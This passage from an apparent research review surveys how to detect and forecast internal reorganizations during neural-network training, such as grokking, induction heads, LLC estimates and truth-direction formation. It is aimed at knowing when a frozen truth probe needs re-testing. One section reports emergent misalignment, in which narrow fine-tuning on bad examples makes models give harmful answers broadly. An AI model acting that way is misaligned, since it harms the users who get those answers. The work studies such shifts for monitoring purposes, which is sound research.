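Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints before fitting the crosscoders, using two simpler signals: accuracy on the grammar task, and the similarity between a model's activations on the same sentences at different checkpoints. The crosscoders then described what had changed, so they shouldn't be counted as detectors of transitions. Fitting one took about 6 hours on an A100 for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Comparing activations takes far less compute, and it would also reveal a rotation of the residual stream, which the LLC can't. In two of the models, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, the activations kept changing long after accuracy had leveled off. This is a problem for a trigger designed to fire on a sudden event, because the change may never quite stop.

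Crosscoders can also miss the failure that matters most for a frozen probe. A common way to decide whether two checkpoints share a feature is to compare the *lengths* of its two directions,

share of the later checkpoint = |d₂| / (|d₁| + |d₂|).

Suppose the feature's direction is (3, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 3) at the second. Its length is 3 at both, so the result is 3/6 = 0.5, meaning the feature is equally present in both. But a frozen probe along the old direction can no longer read it. The crosscoder has both directions, so computing the angle between them would reveal the change. *Learning to Read Out* tracks changes in both the direction and the length of each feature, although it studies the output weights that turn activations into token predictions.

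Another approach classifies the state of the whole run rather than tracking individual features. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a series of measurements comes from a process moving among a few unseen states. For each task, they trained a network 40 times with different random seeds, computed 14 summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, and inferred the states by fitting the model to those statistics.

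On modular addition, a standard grokking task, some runs went directly from the starting state to the state where the network generalizes. Others passed through one or two intermediate states and took thousands of epochs longer (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The fastest route began with a moderate fall in the size of the weights, while the slower ones began with a smaller or larger fall. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning.

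These states don't always match reorganizations. The network memorized its training data entirely within the starting state, so the hidden Markov model showed no change of state. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, learning was smooth and all 40 runs followed the same path, but the hidden Markov model still divided that path into several states. A trigger based on changes of state would have missed the memorization and raised false alarms on CIFAR-100.

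Hu and colleagues fitted the states to dozens of complete runs of the same task, but the developer of a large model may train it only once. States learned from smaller models might carry over, although somebody would have to test that. Hu and colleagues also state that their analysis of learning speed is not a forecast.

### Coarse checkpoints and changing circuits

A change can look sudden because nobody saved a checkpoint in the middle of it. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined about ten checkpoints from each of three models in the billion-parameter class. The features Xu tracked included attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo-1B, 7% of heads were sinks after 117 billion tokens and 70% were after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the share could have risen steadily over the 147 billion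 tokens between those checkpoints. That interval is almost 60 times the width of the induction window that Olsson and colleagues found.

In Pythia-1B, induction heads and attention sinks both first appeared in substantial numbers at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion, so the entire window from 2.5 to 5 billion would fit between the two. Xu therefore treats the coincidence as a limit of the data rather than as evidence of a single transition. More closely spaced checkpoints exist for Pythia, but for OLMoE-1B-7B, the third model, the earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when induction heads are already present.

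The more troubling result for a trigger is that the number of induction heads settled early, but which heads they were kept changing. Xu compared the heads that passed the test when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. Of all the heads that passed at either point, only about a third passed at both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads at first gave the relevant token over 150 times as much attention as a typical position, but by the end they gave it no more than three times as much, and other heads had taken over. OLMo only gained heads. A detector designed to detect the arrival of induction would have raised one alarm early in training and missed this turnover. Nobody knows whether such turnover disturbs truth probes, but it is a lasting change in how the network computes something.

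Looking back can also make early warnings seem better than they are. Xu measured how many directions a head's outputs spread over and found that this number often rose before the head began behaving as an induction head. In one Pythia head, it rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the induction behavior was still weak at 1.1 billion and strong by 6.3 billion. However, Xu tracked heads already known to end up in the circuit. The measure also rose in heads that later lost the induction pattern, and ranking all heads by it put attention sinks and general-purpose heads above the induction heads. An observer without the final model would have had many candidates to choose from.

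Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, guarded against this kind of hindsight by fixing the questions before downloading any checkpoints. The study concerns previous-token heads, which mark each token with the one before it so that induction heads can use that information. Each attention head has a matrix that determines how strongly one position attends to another. In finished models that encode position by rotating vectors, as Pythia does, the strongest previous-token heads have matrices with an unusually large rotational part. If the large rotational part appeared before the head formed, an observer could use it to predict which head would become a previous-token head.

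Li examined 22 checkpoints from each of two smaller Pythia models. Every head started out looking like a random matrix, and the rotational signature of previous-token heads appeared along with the behavior, not before it. Xu also found that the spread of directions gave no lead time for these heads. Neither study rules out that some other measurement would give a warning, but the obvious structural signature of a previous-token head is useful only for recognizing it once it exists.

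### The LLC in a billion-parameter model

The language model that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages is hundreds of times smaller than even Pythia-1B, so LLC estimates may not mean the same thing at larger scales. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They chose the task of closing nested brackets because they could independently identify which parts of the model perform it. By removing parts and seeing what failed, they traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the processing blocks between them). They then tested whether estimates of local geometry agreed with this result.

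The standard sampler ran into trouble immediately. The LLC is supposed to describe the weights *near* a checkpoint, but under the usual settings the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the pull back to the checkpoint enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. So they considered only disturbances small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region the loss was very nearly a simple bowl, and the estimate for a component reduced to

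½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and s is a number set by the analyst. A direction with sμ = 100 adds about 0.495 to the total and one with sμ = 0.01 adds about 0.005, so the formula roughly counts the sharply curved directions and halves the result. What counts as sharp depends on s, and the curvatures have no natural gap at which to draw the line. Over the upper part of the range that Ji and colleagues tried, making s a hundred times larger raised the estimate about sixteenfold.

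This makes it harder to use the theory to interpret a jump in the LLC estimate. It doesn't undo the finding that LLC estimates in Pythia models track how hard the models are to compress, because an estimate can be related to compressibility without being the quantity that the theory defines.

The match with the model's actual mechanisms was mixed. Between one checkpoint and the next, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance to the model's predictions. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own importance with that of the median component, so most of the relationship came from a trend across the whole model. This is a serious weakness for locating a mechanism. It is less serious for a trigger, which has to signal when to retest but not where the change is. Even so, a trend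 shared by the whole model does not show whether a change involves truth or brackets.

The results also depended on the text. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, though Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for that case.

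Ji and colleagues fitted linear probes for the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, which the model learned to represent during training. The share of variance the probe explained rose from 3% to 68%. Estimates from the unrestricted sampler followed this rise with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the measures confined to the checkpoint's neighborhood followed it. But the unrestricted sampler's estimates are also the hardest to justify as estimates of the LLC, because it wandered far from the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues think these estimates mostly reflect another trend shared across the model, in which case the correlation may be only weak evidence about this particular variable.

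The LLC evidence is also largely retrospective, because these researchers estimated the curve on checkpoints from completed runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats detecting transitions and forecasting a model's behavior as separate topics, and the results so far fall under detection.

### A sharp turn during fine-tuning

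Fine-tuning is in some ways a better place to look for transitions, because the runs are short enough for researchers to save a checkpoint every few steps, and they can choose to study a behavior that matters for safety. One such behavior is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

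In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the model learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and that the transition was visible in both the trained weights and the model's behavior.

Their setup made the internal change unusually easy to watch. They left the original weights alone and trained only a *rank-1 adapter*, which consists of two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the adapter adds

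(a · x) · b, times a fixed scale,

to the output of one weight matrix. The vector a determines when the adapter acts, and b determines what it adds. Instead of following billions of weights, a researcher can follow these two vectors and see when they turn.

The measure of turning is a local cosine. If v(t) is one of the vectors at step t, it is the cosine of the angle between

v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t).

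The measure is the cosine between two displacements, from the vector's current position to its positions five steps later and five steps earlier. If the vector moves in a straight line, the displacements point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the displacements from (1, 0) are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. If it goes back the way it came, the cosine is +1. A sharp turn appears as a peak in a curve that is otherwise close to −1. Computing the measure requires waiting five steps for the later checkpoint, but that delay hardly matters in fine-tuning.

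Noise can also produce a peak. Random movements in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so if steady learning slows down and noise dominates, the cosine rises towards 0 even though the vector has not settled into a new direction.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated and extended the experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, for about 700 steps each. If the turn in the adapter marks the onset of misalignment, it should recur when the misalignment returns. To measure behavior, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions at every 25th checkpoint, and another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence.

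Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and saw a spike in the local cosine near step 200 of the first bad phase, but no such spike in the later phases. The cosine rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the model was getting better or worse, and the swings grew larger as the cycles went on. They found no consistent relationship between these movements and the rate of misaligned answers.

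Two details make this refutation less decisive. First, the cosine plots come from the rank-1 adapter, but Rao and colleagues compare the spike with a behavioral plot from a larger adapter, applied to many more of the model's weights. They do report the same lack of connection in both settings. Second, the training data was flawed, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With that data, the good phase realigned the model within 40 examples, and the second round of bad advice did not misalign it again, so the absence of a spike in that round does not count against the measure. After the researchers made the answers similar in length, the model could go back and forth between the two behaviors.

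The internal change may also come first, with the behavior following later. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behavior shifted well after a peak in the size of the gradients and treat the peak as an early warning. Under that view, Rao and colleagues should not expect the peak and the behavioral shift to coincide. But they saw no clear gradient peak either, apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious, and misaligned answers became common soon after the first bad phase began. A developer who retested a truth probe at step 200 because of that spike would have had no better reason to choose that step than step 100 or 300.

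## Experiments that try to detect a transition in advance

A measurement is useful as an early warning only if it shifts early enough before the transition on new runs and does not shift in the same way on runs where the transition never happens. Finding a measurement that shifted first in a finished run is not enough, because hindsight usually turns one up. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out rules for testing early warnings and applies them to several hundred training runs. Most other studies of early warnings meet only some of these rules.

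### Scoring an alarm

Under Howe's rules, a detector may use only the measurements up to the current step and may raise one alarm per run. If the alarm comes at step 5,400 and the event at step 6,400, the lead time is 1,000 steps. A run with an event but no alarm is a miss, and an alarm after the event gets no credit. A run where the event never happens is a *negative run*, and any alarm on it is a false alarm. A study has to report lead times, misses and false alarms together, because it is easy to do well on any one of them alone. For example, a detector that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run never misses and has the longest possible lead time, but it also raises a false alarm on every negative run.

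A run that is negative only because training stopped too soon is a weaker test for false alarms, because an alarm on it may have been right. Better tests are runs in which the network has settled on the wrong structure, or in which researchers built the network so that the ability cannot form.

A *blind test* guards against hindsight. The researcher fixes the definition of the event, the alarm threshold and the forecast before training new networks, then scores the forecasts once. The definition should use an absolute value, such as 99% test accuracy. Howe initially dated each event to when a run reached half of its own highest score, which is unknown until the run ends. Outliers distorted that definition twice before Howe dropped it.

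### Grokking seen from the inside

Most of these studies use grokking because a small network can go through the whole process in minutes and it is easy to tell when the transition happens. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that there are signs to detect before the transition. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of all possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but got the others right only after about 10,000 epochs.

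They then worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns. The sum 100 + 50 is 113 more than 37, so it ends at the same angle. The network does this at five frequencies at once and picks the answer that best fits all of them.

The five frequencies made two measures of progress possible. *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing all the other frequencies, so it measures how well the general algorithm does by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing the five, so it measures how well the network does from memory. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The general algorithm formed first, and the jump came later, while weight decay (a constant pressure towards smaller weights) was removing the memorized answers.

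However, someone watching the run live would not have known which five frequencies to keep. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the two measures to other operations from group theory, partly to address the worry that the technique might work for only one task.

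The amount of warning possible depends on what ends the delay. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the memorizing solution as a valley that the network leaves only when training noise happens to push it over a barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time is then proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size could turn a wait of 100 steps into one of 10,000. In a simple escape of this kind, the time already spent in the valley does not help predict how much is left, and a detector could catch the escape only once it was under way.

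Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, which eliminates sampling noise, and their networks still grokked.

### Signals that need no finished algorithm

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), an early attempt, used oscillations in the training loss during the first epochs to predict whether a run would grok, but not when. Three studies from 2026 monitor a signal throughout the run and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

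Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures the curvature of the loss surface by checking whether the order of two training steps matters. Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this from the same starting weights with B first. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths at the starting weights.

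Suppose a network has a single weight w, starting at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and batch B has ½(w + 1)². Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.01. Training on B first ends at 0.01. The end points are 0.02 apart and the first step in each order has length 0.1, so the defect is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If both losses were straight lines, the order would make no difference and the defect would be 0.

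*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses the activations just before the output layer instead. Its measure, computed on held-out examples, is the average squared distance between the centers of different answer classes, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's center. This ratio rises when examples with the same answer cluster together, away from the rest. With "true" and "false" as the two classes, it would come close to a direct test of a truth probe, because it compares the gap between the two class averages with the spread around them.

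Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, need no labels. They calculate how the variation in a network's activations divides among perpendicular directions. If there are d directions and direction k has a share pₖ of the variance, the *spectral entropy* is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

With four directions, equal shares give a value of 1, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. A falling value means the activations are concentrating in fewer directions.

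| Signal | When the alarm comes | Reported lead | Negative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Above 20 and above ten times its early value | 200 to 112,000 steps, in 26 of 27 runs that grokked | Six, with no count of alarms |
| Class separation (Golwala) | Above 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | 500 to 1,300 steps, in 8 of 8 runs | None |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Falls by more than 0.05 within five measurements | 1,020 steps on average, in 10 of 10 runs | One type of network, in which entropy collapsed |

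The lead times for class separation come from networks trained on modular multiplication, and the lead times for entropy come from networks trained on modular addition. Xu's networks learned either to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions or to track how deeply brackets are nested.

A long lead is of limited use if the alarm doesn't indicate when the event will come. In three of Xu's bracket runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 every time, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu fits the lead times closely with a formula based on the time of grokking, which an observer doesn't yet know when the alarm comes. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if an alarm always came at step 1,000, the lead would equal the time of grokking minus 1,000, and a formula based on that time would fit perfectly.

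Golwala's alarm no longer gave advance warning when the training set was larger. It came 500 steps after generalization with 40% of the possible pairs and at the same step as generalization with 50%. Golwala attributes this to the geometry and the accuracy changing almost together when data is plentiful. But these networks generalized at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm compares the ratio with its value at step 3,000, so the rule left almost no time for an alarm before generalization.

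Golwala also changed the training settings as soon as the alarm came. With the settings unchanged, three networks generalized 500 to 1,300 steps later. When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth, they took 10,100 to 13,900 steps. After a similar cut in the learning rate, two of the three did not generalize within the experiment's 20,000 steps. The alarm seems to show that a network is ready to generalize if training continues as before.

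Truong and colleagues do try to give a date. Their formula for the number of steps left is

245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65,

where H is the current entropy and 0.609 is its average value at the moment of grokking. An entropy of 0.70 gives about 4,700 steps. However, their 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way, so the forecast would be anything from immediately to 10,700 steps ahead. They also report an average error of only about 4%, but they measured it one step before the event. The threshold itself is approximate, because the entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In at least one run it was therefore above 0.609 when the network generalized.

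There is even less evidence on false alarms. Xu trained six control networks without weight decay and counts them as free of false positives because none of them grokked. But a false alarm is an alarm without the event, so the count should depend on whether the defect crossed its threshold in those runs. Xu mentions that curvature grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in earlier runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold increase that forms part of the alarm rule.

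Truong and colleagues report a clear false alarm from their own method. In a network without attention layers, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They conclude that entropy collapse is not sufficient for grokking. Their alarm also missed half of the ten runs on a different task, combining permutations, where the networks generalized so early that the five-measurement window was too slow to catch the fall in entropy.

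### An alarm scored on runs that never generalized

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report misses, false alarms and lead time together. At every step, they record the probability the network assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarize these probabilities as 19 percentiles. They then fit a linear rule for how the percentiles change within a short window of steps. The signal is the relative error of this fit, which grows when the network stops changing in a regular way.

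They tested it on 17 new runs of modular addition, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. The AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.93. But an alarm needs a threshold, and the thresholds they tried did much less well:

| Alarm when the error exceeds | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
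| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

At the middle setting, which Wang and colleagues had fixed in advance, six of the ten alarms were false. The 95% interval for the median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. A better threshold may exist, but researchers would have to choose it without seeing the test runs. That seems hard, because on another set of seeds the same setting caught none of the grokking runs, though it also raised no false alarms. The main test had only five grokking runs, so each one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

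Wang and colleagues present the signal as a way to find periods worth a closer look, and say it isn't a universal early warning. The signal is probably no worse than the other signals, since the studies with seemingly better results counted false alarms differently.

### Collapse after generalization

A network can also lose its general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A small transformer trained on modular addition also collapsed. A developer who validated a probe at the peak and then watched only training accuracy would have seen no reason to test the probe again.

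Prakash and Martin's main signal needs no training or test data. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between its columns. Random-matrix theory gives the range where these eigenvalues should fall. An eigenvalue far above that range is a *correlation trap*. Shuffling destroys any learned pattern, so a trap points to something abnormal in the values themselves, such as a large shift in their average.

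The first layer of the digit network had no traps at peak accuracy and 7.5 on average at the end. The traps appeared as the collapse began, so they could be used to detect it but not to forecast it. A second measure, the exponent α of the tail of the eigenvalue distribution, fell below its supposed ideal of 2 only after accuracy had dropped. In the transformer, α moved in the opposite direction. The size of the weights and three measures from earlier work on grokking did not clearly mark the collapse.

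Prakash and Martin also trained the digit network with weight decay. Its accuracy barely fell, but traps still appeared in both hidden layers, so an alarm triggered by the first trap would have gone off here too.

### Forecasting induction heads

Howe gets much better results by starting from a known mechanism. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so if a previous-token head forms first, its appearance can be used as an early warning that induction heads may form.

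Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. The artificial language they were trained on repeats stretches of text at varying distances, so a network cannot predict the repeats from position alone and has to learn induction. The alarm goes off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. The transition counts as having happened when the network's advantage in predicting repeated text reaches 2 nats, or about 7.4 times as much probability on the right token, at two evaluations in a row.

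The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The networks' alarms came in nearly the same order as their events (rank correlation 0.977). Alarms came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15% of the time from the start of training to the event.

A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, after Howe chose its threshold in hindsight to give it the best chance. But its median lead was 50 steps, and at worst it fired 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, since a rule can rank runs perfectly by detecting each event as it happens.

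The extra 925 steps matter less for re-validation than they would for preventing the change. A developer could wait for the loss to drop and then test the probe again. An earlier alarm mainly helps with preparation, such as saving checkpoints more often or relying less on the probe in the meantime. Testing the probe right at the alarm would be too early, as it would be at the plateaus in the LLC.

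To use the alarm to forecast when the event would happen, Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval meant to contain 90% of events. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. This is a real improvement on predicting the same step for every run, since always guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. According to Howe, earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox uses the training settings to predict when induction heads form, which gives the same step for all 30 networks.

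### Runs where induction cannot form

Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn induction from. The other five had only one layer, and an induction circuit needs two. None of the 15 triggered an alarm.

Howe had expected false alarms from the ten networks without repetition and built a harder test when none came. In the original language, the next token depends only on the current one, apart from the repeats, so a previous-token head is useless without them. In the new "trap" language, the next token depends on both the current token and the one before it, so a previous-token head is useful even where the network can't learn induction.

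The simple alarm then went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had always detected the previous-token head correctly, but in this language the head was no longer a sign that induction would follow.

Howe's repair, also specified before the test, required a second sign at the same evaluation, the first gradual improvement in predicting repeated text. This sign was unreliable alone, and in the original language its timing was almost unrelated to that of the event. The combined alarm gave no false positives in the ten blocked trap runs. In ten trap runs where induction formed, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

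The combined alarm also did not fire on ten blocked runs in the original language. Twenty runs without a false alarm are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. Because the repair requires a change in behavior, it wouldn't work for reorganizations that leave behavior unchanged, which are the ones a developer is most likely to overlook.

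### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe then tested the original rule blind. The rule predicted that the event would occur between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. All ten events fell in that range with a wider network and less repetition, and nine of ten did with a new language of the original type. Neither test produced a false alarm on its three blocked runs.

However, these changes happened to leave the pace of learning about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event grew 2.27 times. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200 steps, far outside the forecast range.

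The ratio of alarm time to event time was more stable than the gap between them. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm time. With an alarm at step 5,400, the event would be expected at about step 6,400, and with an alarm at step 10,800, at about step 12,900.

Howe noticed this ratio only after seeing the data, so it needed its own blind test. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, then trained five networks at a new learning rate. All five events fell within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

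This rule is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,400, it gives a range of about 5,990 to 7,340, which is 1,350 steps wide instead of 300. That covers most of the period in which the original 30 networks acquired induction. The ratio is therefore more useful for adjusting a forecast to new training settings than for distinguishing two runs with the same settings. Howe has no tested explanation for why the ratio is about 1.19 and expects that it may vary with the architecture or the ability.

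### Forecasts that failed

Howe reports the failures in as much detail as the successes, which makes the successes easier to believe. The plans and results are in a public code repository with dated entries, but not in an outside registry.

Many of the failures came from 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and images of digits. Interventions in some runs changed the time to generalization by a factor of up to about 100. On the digit runs, a forecaster that combined several measurements did well at first, with a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure.

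Howe then applied the forecaster to runs with interventions that held the weights at unusual sizes, and most of its advance warning disappeared. The forecaster had used the size of the weights to avoid false alarms, and the interventions broke the connection between that size and generalization. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms. The forecaster's sensitivity to interventions is a problem for a long training run, where developers may change the data or the learning rate partway through.

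Thresholds did not transfer between modular arithmetic and digits in either direction. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. The negative runs in that set had formed the right structure but could not generalize, and they showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before their transitions.

The most instructive failure was a spectral signal that needed no labels. In validation, it had a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the study. On fresh runs, it raised false alarms, and inspecting individual runs showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training recipe, which a developer would already know about. The signal had seemed to forecast generalization because those changes also affected the timing of generalization.

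This shows how much better a label-free signal can perform on a test set in which the cause of the event leaves its own detectable trace. It doesn't refute the entropy signal of Truong and colleagues, which is a different measure.

### Moving to a large model

This is hard to do with a large model for practical reasons. A developer usually trains such a model once, so there is no group of 30 runs to calibrate an interval on. Public checkpoints do not help much. Howe found that previous-token heads came before induction in three families of open models, and a checkpoint of OLMo-2 at one billion tokens has previous-token heads but not induction. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined acquired induction at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, so there are no differences in timing to forecast.

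There are also no negative runs, in which the transition never happens. Nobody is likely to pay for a second frontier model just to test for false alarms. Howe suggests building a library of runs in which the transition is blocked, by removing the training signal for an ability or using an architecture that cannot support it. Small models would make this affordable, but a threshold or ratio from small models might not hold for a large one.

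Identifying the precursor is the hardest part. Researchers knew about previous-token heads because they had already reverse-engineered induction circuits, but most abilities that matter for safety have not been analyzed this way. Even for the previous-token head, Li found no structural sign that preceded it.

A detector for re-validation would also have to be able to raise more than one alarm per run. Howe's rules allow only one, which suits an ability that a model gains and keeps. But the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads after forming them, and the score of its best head had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

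All of these studies forecast changes in what a network can do. An alarm for a truth probe needs to predict when the probe will fail, so it should be tested both on runs where the probe fails and on runs where the network reorganizes but the probe keeps working. None of these studies tested an alarm on either kind of run.

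## How truth directions form and move during training

Anyone designing an alarm for a truth probe has to anticipate changes in the truth direction, so they need to know when that direction appears and how it changes afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from refitted probes, which researchers train from scratch at each checkpoint. These show how well a linear classifier can separate true statements from false ones at that checkpoint, but not whether a frozen probe, trained at an earlier checkpoint, still works.

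### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a truth direction forms during pre-training, even though the model is trained only to predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

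Annotators labelled each event in 2,913 news articles as having happened or not. About 2% of the events were labelled as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for this clustering, because the labels concern events rather than statements. For example, "The mayor did not resign" mentions an event that didn't happen, but the sentence may be true.

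To study the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which every text has four tokens: two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows that subject in the training data.

Suppose ρ is 0.99 and a model has memorized every correct attribute. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do for the last token is to give the correct attribute a probability of about 99% every time. If it checks the first pair, it can give nearly 100% after a match and spread its probability evenly after a mismatch. This saves log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, on each true text and log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits, on each false one. With many possible attributes, the average saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

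H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The saving is largest, 1 bit, when half the texts are false. At ρ = 0.999 it is only 0.011 bits.

Tracking truth lowers the loss only on the last token. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, the second subject adds 9 bits however good the model is, because it is random. Each attribute adds about 0.17 bits on average if the model doesn't track truth. Tracking it lowers the total from about 9.34 bits to 9.26, or by less than 1%. In ordinary text, where few tokens depend so directly on whether an earlier statement was true, the aggregate loss may barely change. The change would be clear in the loss on false texts alone, where the loss on the last token falls from about 15.6 bits to 9.

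### How normalization makes truth readable

In the simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed, a single attention layer averages over the tokens so far, so the activation after "France Paris" is the sum of a contribution from "France" and one from "Paris". No linear probe can separate true statements from false ones using such sums. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so a linear probe gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones. It therefore can't put both true statements above its threshold and both false ones below.

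Normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length, removes this obstacle. During training, the contributions of subjects and attributes come to oppose each other. For example, "France" adds a component that represents Paris, and "Paris" subtracts it. If the subject and attribute match, these components cancel and leave a short vector. If they don't match, the vector is longer, so normalization shrinks all of its components more.

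Suppose each of these components has a strength of 1 before the averaging. The activation then has length √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. Both activations contain a marker of length 1 for the token's position. Normalization shrinks this marker to 1/√2 (about 0.71) in true statements and 1/√3 (about 0.58) in false ones. A probe that reads only this marker, with a threshold of 0.64, would perfectly separate true statements from false ones.

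The rescaling also helps with prediction. After a true pair, the components that point to the next correct attribute are larger, so the model gives that attribute a higher probability.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer transformer on this language, with ρ at 0.99, and refitted probes during training. The model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. The probes couldn't separate true from false until about batch 7,500, after training on around a million texts, when they improved abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorized attribute less probability on false texts.

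The direction appeared later when false texts were rarer, though it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It did not appear when every text was true, although the simpler analysis had predicted that it would. A model that learns its own attention can ignore the first pair, and attending to that pair does not improve its predictions when all the texts are true.

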